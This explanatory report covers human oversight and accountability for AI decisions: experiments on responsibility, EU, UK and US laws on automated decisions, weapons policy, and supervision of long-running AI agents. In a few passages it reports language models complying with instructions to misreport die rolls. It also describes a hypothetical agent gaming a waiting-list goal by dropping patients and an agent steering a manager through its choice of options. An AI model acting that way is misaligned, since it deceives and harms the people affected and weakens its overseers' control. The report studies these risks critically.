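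Safety improved and responsibility fell only when participants were left with a single action. Cutting their options from six to two had neither effect. Participants could still reject the single action, but Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice because doing nothing could not save the drone. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

Participants who had a choice divided responsibility among themselves, the AI and its developer. All groups held the AI and the developer about equally responsible, which is odd if only people can be morally responsible. Participants without a choice felt less responsible but didn't blame the developer significantly more, although in real life a developer would have designed the restriction. Faas and colleagues summarise their results as showing no change in ratings of the AI either, but their detailed results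 show that these ratings differed significantly between participants with one option and those with six.

Nobody could have prevented the crash in the last video, yet people with two or more options felt more responsible for it than people with one. Their feelings seem to have followed the appearance of choice more closely than their actual control. An organisation could therefore make its overseers feel responsible by giving them buttons that do nothing useful, and they might then accept blame that belongs to someone else. The participants were not trained drone operators and no real drone crashed, so professionals might judge their own part better.

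### Profiting from a wrong nobody ordered

People can also hand over a decision because they want a bad result without having to ask for it. Wiener could only suspect such motives, but researchers can test for them by giving people a reason to lie and comparing how they behave with and without a machine.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so participants could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had rolled. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them, and instructed it by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

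Almost everyone who reported their own die rolls was honest. Fewer were honest when they wrote rules for the machine, and fewer still when they chose its examples. Only a small minority stayed honest when they just had to set a goal. Given written instructions to cheat, human agents often refused to cheat as fully as they were told to, while language models usually complied. Specific prohibitions against cheating reduced the models' compliance, but newer models may respond differently.

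This is probably because the methods differ in how plainly a person has to state the lie. A person who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has put the lie into words, while one who turns a dial towards profit has written nothing false. But anyone who thinks about it for a moment knows that the dial will cause misreporting, because nothing else can raise the payment. If each point pays one cent, ten honest rolls earn 35 cents on average, and ten reported sixes earn 60.

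A vague goal gives the person who set it a better excuse outside the laboratory, because there are usually honest ways to reach it. Suppose a hospital manager will get a bonus if waiting times fall, and she tells an AI agent to shorten the waiting list. The agent removes every patient who has missed one phone call. She never ordered this and may not have thought of it, but she gets the bonus while some sick people lose their places. If asked, she can truthfully say her instruction was reasonable.

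Her defence would be good the first time if nobody could have expected what happened. It would be much weaker if she saw the list shrink by a third overnight and didn't ask why. People who set goals for machines should have to say which methods are off limits and find out how a surprisingly good result came about, because otherwise they have a reason to stay ignorant.

### Remedies

One proposal is strict liability for deployers, which would make whoever puts a system into use pay for the harm it does, even if they took reasonable care. Its main advantage is the incentive it creates. Suppose a company runs 40 test cars, and a second employee in every car would cost $2.4 million a year in total and cut the yearly chance of a fatal crash from 20% to 5%. If a death costs the company $20 million, the second employees save it $3 million a year on average, so they are worth paying for. If courts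 put two-thirds of the blame on a driver who can't pay, they save the company only $1 million, and it has a financial reason to leave them out. (All these figures are invented.)

The rule fits Uber, which built the system, ran the cars and employed the driver. It fits the Tesla case badly, because McGee arguably put the car into use, and a rule aimed only at deployers might have spared the manufacturer from liability. Strict liability also does not explain why someone died. Uber's quick settlement paid Herzberg's family but did not make anyone at the company answer for switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

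Each important choice needs a named owner who can explain it. At Uber, one person could have owned the decision to cut the crew to one, another the one-second delay before braking, and another the decision to switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. But a company may name someone junior, who then takes the blame for choices she had little control over. Naming an owner is worth little unless she can refuse to approve the choice and has the money and staff to fix the problems she finds.

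An owner is also easier to hold to account if records show who set each threshold, when, and what errors they expected. Investigators knew where Vasquez was looking almost second by second, but Uber could not document how often its supervisors had checked on drivers, because it kept records only when they found an infraction. This imbalance is probably common, since machines automatically log what operators do, while managers make many of their decisions in meetings. Blame will tend to fall on the people whose actions are better recorded. Keeping a log of design decisions takes little effort, although people will write more cautiously if they know a court may read it.

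The remaining remedy is not to make people overseers unless they can change the outcome. This would rule out the single-option drone task, where the person's only role is to take the blame. Vasquez's job is a harder case, because she could have stopped the car. But she had to work alone at night, watching a machine that mostly worked, and Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that people can't keep up that kind of attention for long. Elish reports that Google changed the direction of its self-driving project because it didn't think it could solve the problem of handing control back to a person in an emergency.

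A company can test whether drivers catch faults before it gives anyone the job, by staging faults on a closed track at unpredictable moments over several ordinary shifts. If 30 of 100 trained drivers miss a fault that would kill someone, the company can't rely on the driver as a safeguard and should add a second person, better alerts or automatic braking before using public roads. If it goes ahead without any of these, it has accepted that risk, and a driver who later misses a fault should not be the only one held responsible.

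## What laws and weapons policies reserve for a human decision

Employers may not want to pay for overseers who can prevent harm, but legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require human involvement. Their rules differ over which decisions a machine may not make alone, what the person involved must be able to do, and who is responsible if the arrangement fails. Few rules reserve a decision entirely for a person. Most let an organisation use a machine as long as someone can review the result, though a real review is much easier to get under some rules than others.

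### When a score is already a decision

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Two examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

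There are three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" is the weak point, because one company can run the software while another company, which doesn't have the software, makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with such a case in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad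 terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low.

The Court's main reason was that if only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank would owe her one that it couldn't give, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. This is close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in moral accountability, and the Court closed it by giving the duty to explain to SCHUFA, which had the information. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody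 complains.

The ruling depends heavily on how lenders behave. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, notes that the other conditions were more clearly met than the requirement that the score be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of lenders' practice. If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and another has staff who read payslips and refuses 60, the same score would almost certainly be a decision for the first bank's applicants and perhaps not for the second's. A credit agency would need to know how its customers use its scores to tell whether it was obeying the law. A hospital might face a similar question about patients just below its alert threshold, if a low score nearly always means that nobody reviews their case.

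### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it, with effect from 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive rule based on safeguards.

Articles 22A to 22D of the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) usually allow a company to let software alone reject a job applicant. The company must tell the applicant about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. The main remaining prohibition covers decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, and it has exceptions. A hospital that let software alone assign intensive care beds would fall under this stricter rule because it would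 use health data.

The main practical difference is when a person must take part. The EU requires this before a significant decision is made, unless an exception applies, whereas Britain requires it only once the applicant asks, and many applicants won't ask.

The British text is firmer than the old one in one respect. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a token signature doesn't exempt it from the rule. But a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations listing what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. A government could therefore widen or narrow the rule without amending the articles.

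### The ability to oversee

The EU's AI Act mostly leaves open who decides, but it requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, halt the system with a stop button or something similar, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

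Article 14 comes closest to reserving a decision for humans in its rule on systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Except in some police and border work, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These requirements concern what overseers can do, so a company could meet them without knowing what share of errors its overseers catch. The requirement to be aware of automation bias seems especially weak, because participants in a study by Gaudeul and colleagues followed a biased system despite a similar warning.

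Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment that delays key obligations and eases requirements for some businesses, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review (2026) reports that the duties for systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

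### Colorado's reviewer

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) describes a competent reviewer in unusual detail. It applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It covers any such decision that software "materially influences", even if an employee signs it. Software materially influences a decision when its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

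If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then correct factual errors in the data and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained to review the decision and have the authority to approve, modify or override it. She must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, must not default to the software's output, and must have enough information to understand the main factors behind that output and its limitations.

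This standard is demanding, but the company has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. A company that rejects 100,000 applicants a year could argue that it can't afford to review every case where someone asks. The more decisions it automated, the stronger this argument would be. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to write rules clarifying the right to review, and the right's practical effect will depend heavily on them.

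Enforcement is also limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the act's first year, the legislature gave the state's law department an extra $46,190, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time employee.

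Someone who thinks a company discriminated against her can still sue under Colorado's existing laws, and the company can't defend itself by blaming the software. The court would divide fault between the software's developer and the company according to how much each was to blame. A contract that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination is generally void, so a large developer generally can't use its bargaining power to move the cost onto its customers.

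Developers must also tell their customers about known limitations and give instructions for human review. This would have helped the hospital whose committee didn't know about its software's weakness with dialysis patients. But the act exempts most health providers, their contractors and federally regulated medical devices from these duties.

### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

California's Senate Bill 947 concerns employers who use software to discipline or dismiss workers. It would be the first such law in the country, according to a press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). The legislature had sent the bill to the governor by early September 2026. Its provisions would take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Allwork.Space, a news site about work.

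CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains the bill's two tests. An employer could not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relied primarily on software, it would have to arrange a human review, notify the worker and give the worker access to the data. The second test matters more, because an employer can easily avoid relying solely on software by adding a manager who clicks "approve". The bill would require that manager to review the decision, which an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as independent corroboration. The analysis adds that the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors would enforce the bill.

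Suppose delivery software recommends dismissing a driver for 12 late deliveries. A manager who checks that the software counted 12 has corroborated very little. If she reads the driver's messages and finds that a bridge was closed that week, she has learned something the software didn't take into account. The rule is much more useful if corroboration means looking for facts like this.

California's privacy agency has issued regulations that cover businesses' use of decision-making technology from 2027. They count a person as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If she meets all three conditions, the technology hasn't replaced human decision-making and falls outside the rules. Businesses therefore have a strong incentive to claim that their reviewers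 qualify.

Another California bill, SB 574, would go further by barring arbitrators, who settle disputes privately in place of a court, from delegating any part of their decision to generative AI. The bill is unusual in reserving the decision itself for a human, however good the software is, so it fits the view of Weizenbaum and Tasioulas better than most of these laws do.

The table compares the main rules.

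| Rule | What it reserves for a person | What the person must be able to do | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Change the decision | The organisation responsible for using the data |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Confirming some biometric matches | Interpret, override and stop the system | The developer for the design, the user for the staffing |
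| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions using sensitive data, unless an exception applies | Have a real influence on the decision | The organisation responsible for using the data |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | A review after a bad outcome, if commercially reasonable | Weigh the evidence and change the decision | The company using the software |
| California: SB 947, as passed by the legislature | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the software's output | The employer |

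Every entry in the last column is an organisation, which gives the reviewer some protection against becoming a legal scapegoat. An organisation can also afford to pay. But holding an organisation liable doesn't necessarily mean that anyone can answer for the decision. In Colorado, a rejected applicant can ask for the software's name, version number and developer, but the act doesn't entitle her to the name of whoever chose the threshold.

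### Signatures without review

There is good evidence that organisations claim human involvement they don't have. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, studied employers who use software to score job applicants. Most said the software only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence suggested the software did more than support decisions.

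In one case study, software rated applicants red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review them all, but he concentrated on the green applicants, reviewed some of the amber ones, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red applicants' rejections as solely automated, even though a person submitted them. It therefore applies the test to each applicant separately, so the same hiring round can pass for the applicants who get interviews and fail for the rest. This is sensible, since the rejected applicants are the ones who need the protection.

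The ICO also does not count the people who designed or configured the software, because they finished their work before the application arrived and could not have changed its result.

These findings make official figures on automated decisions hard to interpret. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of the large ones, said they made automated decisions. It adds that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead. In a survey of 1,000 recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many businesses don't describe what they do in the terms the law uses.

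A regulator could check such claims using logs of how long a manager had each file open and whether he opened the applicant's answers at all. If he rejects 300 red applicants in 15 minutes, he has spent an average of three seconds on each, which is not enough to read an application. The logs would be better evidence of a cursory review than a high rate of agreement with the software, which a careful reviewer might have too. Colorado requires companies to keep for three years the records they need to show compliance, but the act doesn't list the reviewer's time among them.

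Software that summarises evidence may be harder to cover by law than software that scores people. Colorado's definition excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft material for people reviewing administrative cases. An official who reads a two-page summary of a 60-page file may decide carefully and still be wrong because the summary left out a doctor's letter. Zheng and colleagues warned about this kind of hidden influence.

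### What a right to challenge is worth

According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO describes the new British rule as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Colorado's rule is similar. Human reviewers often worsen the decisions of accurate software, so a right to human review may not be worth much.

The best argument for it is that appeals are not a random sample of cases. Suppose software rejects 1,000 loan applicants and is wrong about 20 of them. A reviewer like the one in the earlier example corrects half of the wrong rejections she sees and overturns one in twenty of the correct ones. The table compares three ways of using this reviewer (the figures are invented, and some are rounded).

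| | She reviews every rejection | She reviews appeals, and wrongly rejected applicants appeal more often | She reviews appeals, and everyone is equally likely to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong rejections among them | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| Wrong rejections corrected | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Correct rejections overturned | 49 | 4 | 5 |
| Errors left, from 20 at the start | 59 | 17 | 24 |
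| Hours of work, at ten minutes a case | 167 | 17 | 17 |

The reviewer who does harm when she checks every case does good when she sees mainly people with a real grievance. Applicants often have information that the software lacks, such as that a debt on their record belongs to someone with the same name. They may also bring documents, which should help her correct more than half of the mistakes.

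In the last column, the appeals do more harm than good, because the wrongly rejected applicants had no better idea than anyone else that something had gone wrong. A right to challenge is therefore much more useful to people who also get an explanation. OQ could hardly have challenged SCHUFA's weights when SCHUFA wouldn't disclose them. Companies have some reason to worry that explanations will also help people who deserved rejection make a better case, but a reviewer who has the evidence should be able to reject most of their appeals.

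Appeals also miss people who don't complain, perhaps because they lack the time or language skills, or don't know that software was involved. If these are also the people the software handles badly, appeals will make its record look better than it is. The Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition, so a regulator can act without waiting for a victim to complain.

Having a person who can change a decision is also valuable for reasons other than accuracy. A worker who loses her job can put her side to someone who has to consider it. She would have nobody to persuade if the reviewer could only read out the software's reasons. This chance to be heard is part of what Tasioulas wanted from human judges, and it is why European Data Protection Board guidance, quoted by the ICO, requires a reviewer with the authority and capability to change the decision.

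Objections to these rules are partly about money and delay. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader version of the California bill in 2025. Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026) reports that he called one of its notice requirements overly burdensome, and the new version requires notice only after an employer has used the software. Automation can also save large sums. The ICO cites an estimate by Britain's welfare department that software for detecting fraud in one benefit could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. But it also cites a survey in which 91% of British adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input, so an agency that removes people to save money could lose some public trust.

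A more serious objection is that human oversight can give false assurance. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is looking over it. Green made a similar criticism of government policies. The objection is strongest against rules that require only that a person take part. It is weaker against Colorado's rule, which at least describes what that person must do, though the attorney general will have few resources to check compliance.

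Both objections are reasons to save human review for cases where it does some good. When a mistake can be put right, a right of appeal does this with fairly few resources. An applicant who gets her loan a month late is worse off, but most of the harm can be reversed. Later review is little use to a patient who needed the bed last night, or to a driver who lost his flat while waiting for someone to read his messages. In those cases the law has to require either that a competent person review the decision before it takes effect, or that there be good enough evidence about the software to justify skipping that review.

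### The use of force

An appeal cannot reverse a death in an air strike, so a rule on weapons has to work before the attack. The main American policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was last substantially revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

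The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't reserve the choice of each target for a person. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it allows such weapons. Senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. American diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is flexible and that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

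For example, a commander might send a weapon to attack any tank it finds in a stretch of desert during the next two hours. He has judged that the area contains enemy tanks and no civilians, but nobody will look at the particular tank before the weapon destroys it. His judgment might be good enough in an empty desert but would be much harder to defend in a town, and the directive gives no test for when such a judgment is good enough. It requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Responsibility therefore stays with the commander, which Sparrow thought unfair if the weapon really chose its own targets.

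The rule on nuclear weapons is narrower and clearer. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. This is a political statement with no means of checking that either country complies. It also doesn't cover the information that reaches the person deciding. In the false alarm of 1960, people fully controlled their response, but the warning they had to judge was wrong. The Biden administration addressed this problem better in its 2022 nuclear policy review, where it promised to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

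Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. They work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that added further consultations in New York, but such resolutions aren't binding. The expert group in Geneva has been working on possible elements of an agreement and is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. One of the hardest questions is whether a text should require human "control" or only "judgment". The choice can matter a great deal, as it does in the American directive.

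With no treaty, some limits have come from companies' contracts. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI developers to permit every lawful military use of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, but left open whether better systems might be. His objection to them was therefore about competence, like Weizenbaum's temporary prohibition. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court.

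Both sides were partly right about who should decide. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, which is a good reason for elected officials to set the limits on weapons. But a law made in public would set those limits better than a directive that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite itself. At about the same time, OpenAI reached an agreement that bars the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. How much that forbids depends largely on the directive, and so on how the Pentagon interprets "appropriate".

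## What happens to human judgement when AI agents do long tasks?

Laws on human review mostly assume there is a decision to review, such as a refused loan or a dismissal. An AI agent that works towards a goal for hours makes hundreds of smaller choices, and the person who set the goal may see only a few of them. Some of those choices depend on values, so she can keep the final say over the task and still have little influence on how it affects other people. After years of working this way, she may be out of practice at making such choices herself.

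### Choices inside the task

Suppose a hospital manager tells an agent to cut an outpatient department's $10 million annual costs by 5%, or $500,000. The agent can read the accounts and contracts, send emails and change bookings. After two days and 600 actions, it asks her to approve a plan that would save $210,000 by buying cheaper supplies, $140,000 by replacing in-person interpreters with a telephone service, and $150,000 by closing the evening clinic.

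| Choice | What the agent did | The value question |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to contact | Emailed 14 suppliers, but no nurses or patients | Whose knowledge counts? |
| What to count | Counted the hospital's spending, but not the wages patients lose by coming in the daytime | Whose costs matter? |
| What to trade off | Chose telephone interpreters | How much misunderstanding is worth $140,000? |
| When to stop | Stopped searching at $500,000 | How hard should it look for a plan that hurts fewer people? |

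None of these steps would look like a moral decision in the agent's log. Emailing suppliers is a sensible way to find savings, and the manager asked for $500,000 in savings without asking the agent to find the kindest way to achieve them. A committee can't look up and change these choices the way it can an alert threshold.

The manager can reject the plan, but she can't easily tell what is missing from it. Perhaps the agent found that filling two vacancies would save $200,000 on temporary doctors, then dropped the idea because recruitment would take four months. That saving would have kept the evening clinic open. The agent did the research, chose the options and wrote the summary, which gave it a great deal of the hidden influence that Zheng and colleagues warned about.

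She could approve every action, but at a minute each, 600 approvals would take ten hours. Or the hospital could require approval for any change worth more than $50,000. That would catch all three parts of this plan, but it would miss a plan of 50 changes worth $10,000 each. She could also give the agent limits at the start, such as a ban on shorter opening hours. Limits work for the values she already knows are at stake, but she may not think about interpreters until she sees them in the plan.

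### Five roles for the person

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles that a person can have while an agent works. The roles describe how a person and a machine share a whole task, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels cover a single decision.

| Role | How the work is shared | In the cost-cutting task |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | She goes through the budget and asks the agent to compare contracts |
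| Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the person can take over any part | She reviews the clinics and leaves supplies to the agent |
| Consultant | The agent leads, but asks for her knowledge and preferences | It asks whether she would rather lose the evening clinic or the interpreters |
| Approver | The agent leads, and asks only at specified risky points | It asks before cancelling a large contract |
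| Observer | The agent acts alone while the person monitors it | She reads a list of the changes |

The definitions of the last two roles follow *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the same five levels and recommends stricter governance at the higher ones.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. Designers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. A program that can use only a calculator might run all day without supervision and never do anything but calculate. The hospital therefore has to decide separately what the agent can do and how often it must involve the manager.

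For value choices, the biggest change probably comes when a person's role shifts from consultant to approver. A consultant hears about choices that depend on her preferences, but an approver hears only about those somebody has listed as risky. The choice to use telephone interpreters may not be listed, because they are legal, cheap and easy to cancel.

The consultant's role has its own weakness, because the agent can ask only if it recognises that a choice depends on preferences. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question even for agents at the lowest level. The models in the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues hardly ever chose to flip a coin or ask for more information, which is a reason to doubt that agents will recognise such choices, though newer models may be better at this.

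Feng and colleagues suggest that the operator's role suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and that the collaborator's role can suit people who want to learn a skill. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates to show buyers how autonomously an agent behaves. The hospital could learn from a certificate what the agent will ask, but not whether the manager will read the question before she clicks "approve".

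### What users do with the power to approve

Much of the evidence about how people supervise agents comes from companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

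More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the interruption rate rose only slightly. Some of the change may also occur because people who distrust an agent are less likely to use it 750 times.

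People's reasons for interrupting the agent had little to do with values. In Anthropic's classification, which Claude carried out, 32% of interruptions supplied technical information or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements. The agent's own stops were more promising, since its most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

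These figures mostly cover short pieces of work, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for days. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

Step-by-step approval is a poor safeguard even on ordinary software work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. But in an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

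Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was about to make the automatic check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. But the fall from 17% to 5% is large and fits what psychologists already knew about monitoring.

The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It could help stop the cost-cutting agent from deleting patient records, but a switch to a cheaper interpreting service would pass because it isn't dangerous in any of these ways.

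Users paid more attention when the agent showed them a plan, rejecting 39% of plans compared with 3% of requests for permission. Plans may have given them more to disagree with, but the difference still suggests that a hospital would do better to ask its manager a few large questions than hundreds of small ones. The plan would have to list the value choices, including options the agent rejected, such as filling the vacancies.

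A plan also leaves many decisions to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, again using Claude to classify them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do (planning), but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it (execution). Each user message set off around ten actions, and sometimes more than 100.

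Letting an agent decide how to carry out a human's plan may be harmless in software, because a decision about which file to edit is usually technical. But if a hospital manager plans to cut costs by 5%, one way to do it is to close the evening clinic. The manager could make every planning decision and still leave the most important value choice to the agent.

In a pilot programme described by Anthropic, researchers at Stanford University studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. In over half of them, people delegated tasks that affected others or were hard to undo. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and usually adapted what Claude produced instead of using it word for word.

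### What people want to keep

In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. People minded less if the machine only advised a person. The participants were judging machines in general, years before AI agents could take on a week's work.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI before directly about agents. Each person considered nine tasks drawn at random from 45, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

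Travel had the highest average score, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. Across all tasks, people wanted to hand over everything in 15% of cases and nothing in 16%. For mental health, they wanted to hand over nothing in almost a third of cases. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of wanting more automation. People wanted less automation if they worried it would make their lives less fulfilling, a concern close to Kuflik's point about letting a service choose a birthday present.

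Participants also rated how much each task affected the well-being of people they cared about. After allowing for trust and other factors, this rating did not predict how much they wanted to delegate the task. That fits poorly with the view that people want to keep moral decisions for themselves. It doesn't contradict Bigman and Gray, because the survey covered everyday tasks and few were as grave as a prison sentence. But a task's effect on someone else may not be enough to make people want to keep it.

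Wheeler and colleagues conclude that a single scale of automation does not distinguish between four things. *Execution* is how much of the work the AI does, *collaboration* is how much the person stays involved, *leadership* is how far the AI directs the work, and *authority* is whether a person must approve important actions or can reverse them. The hospital manager might let the agent do all the calculations, join in when it compares clinics, let it choose the order of the work, and decide for herself whether any clinic closes.

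They describe what people typically want as "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person decides the important points. Their evidence for this is limited. When participants described in their own words how they wanted the AI to do a task, 48% of the answers asked it to do the work itself and 66% asked it to help or advise, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override. Others may have taken that right for granted, and the survey did not ask about authority separately.

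The participants knew AI well and probably liked it more than most Americans do. They were judging imaginary agents, mostly with their own tasks in mind. Managers might say in a survey that they would gladly delegate the cost review, but patients who need an interpreter have at least as much reason to care who makes that choice.

### How AI companies divide their own work

AI companies have handed more of their own work to AI agents than most organisations have, and they say that people still choose the direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the company, people still choose what to study and which findings to follow up, and decide when to expand,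 halt or release a system.

OpenAI's figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a very small part of the text that agents produced, but the amount of text is a poor measure of who decides, because a one-sentence decision can lead to thousands of lines of code. An agent can also influence a researcher's priorities without writing any plan, by picking which 5 of 50 results to show.

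Anthropic has published less about who decides what in its own research. It reports that on its staff's hardest tasks, Claude Code's success rate doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in one test to reproducing nearly all of them within fifteen months. Reproducing a result has a clear standard for success, unlike choosing which results are worth having.

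All of these are the companies' own accounts of themselves. In a survey by Anthropic, its staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive, but such self-reports can be wrong. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed another Anthropic survey, which the company had used in a risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were asked. Nobody outside these companies has checked how often researchers reject an agent's suggestions about what to study next.

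### Rules that tell models what to leave to people

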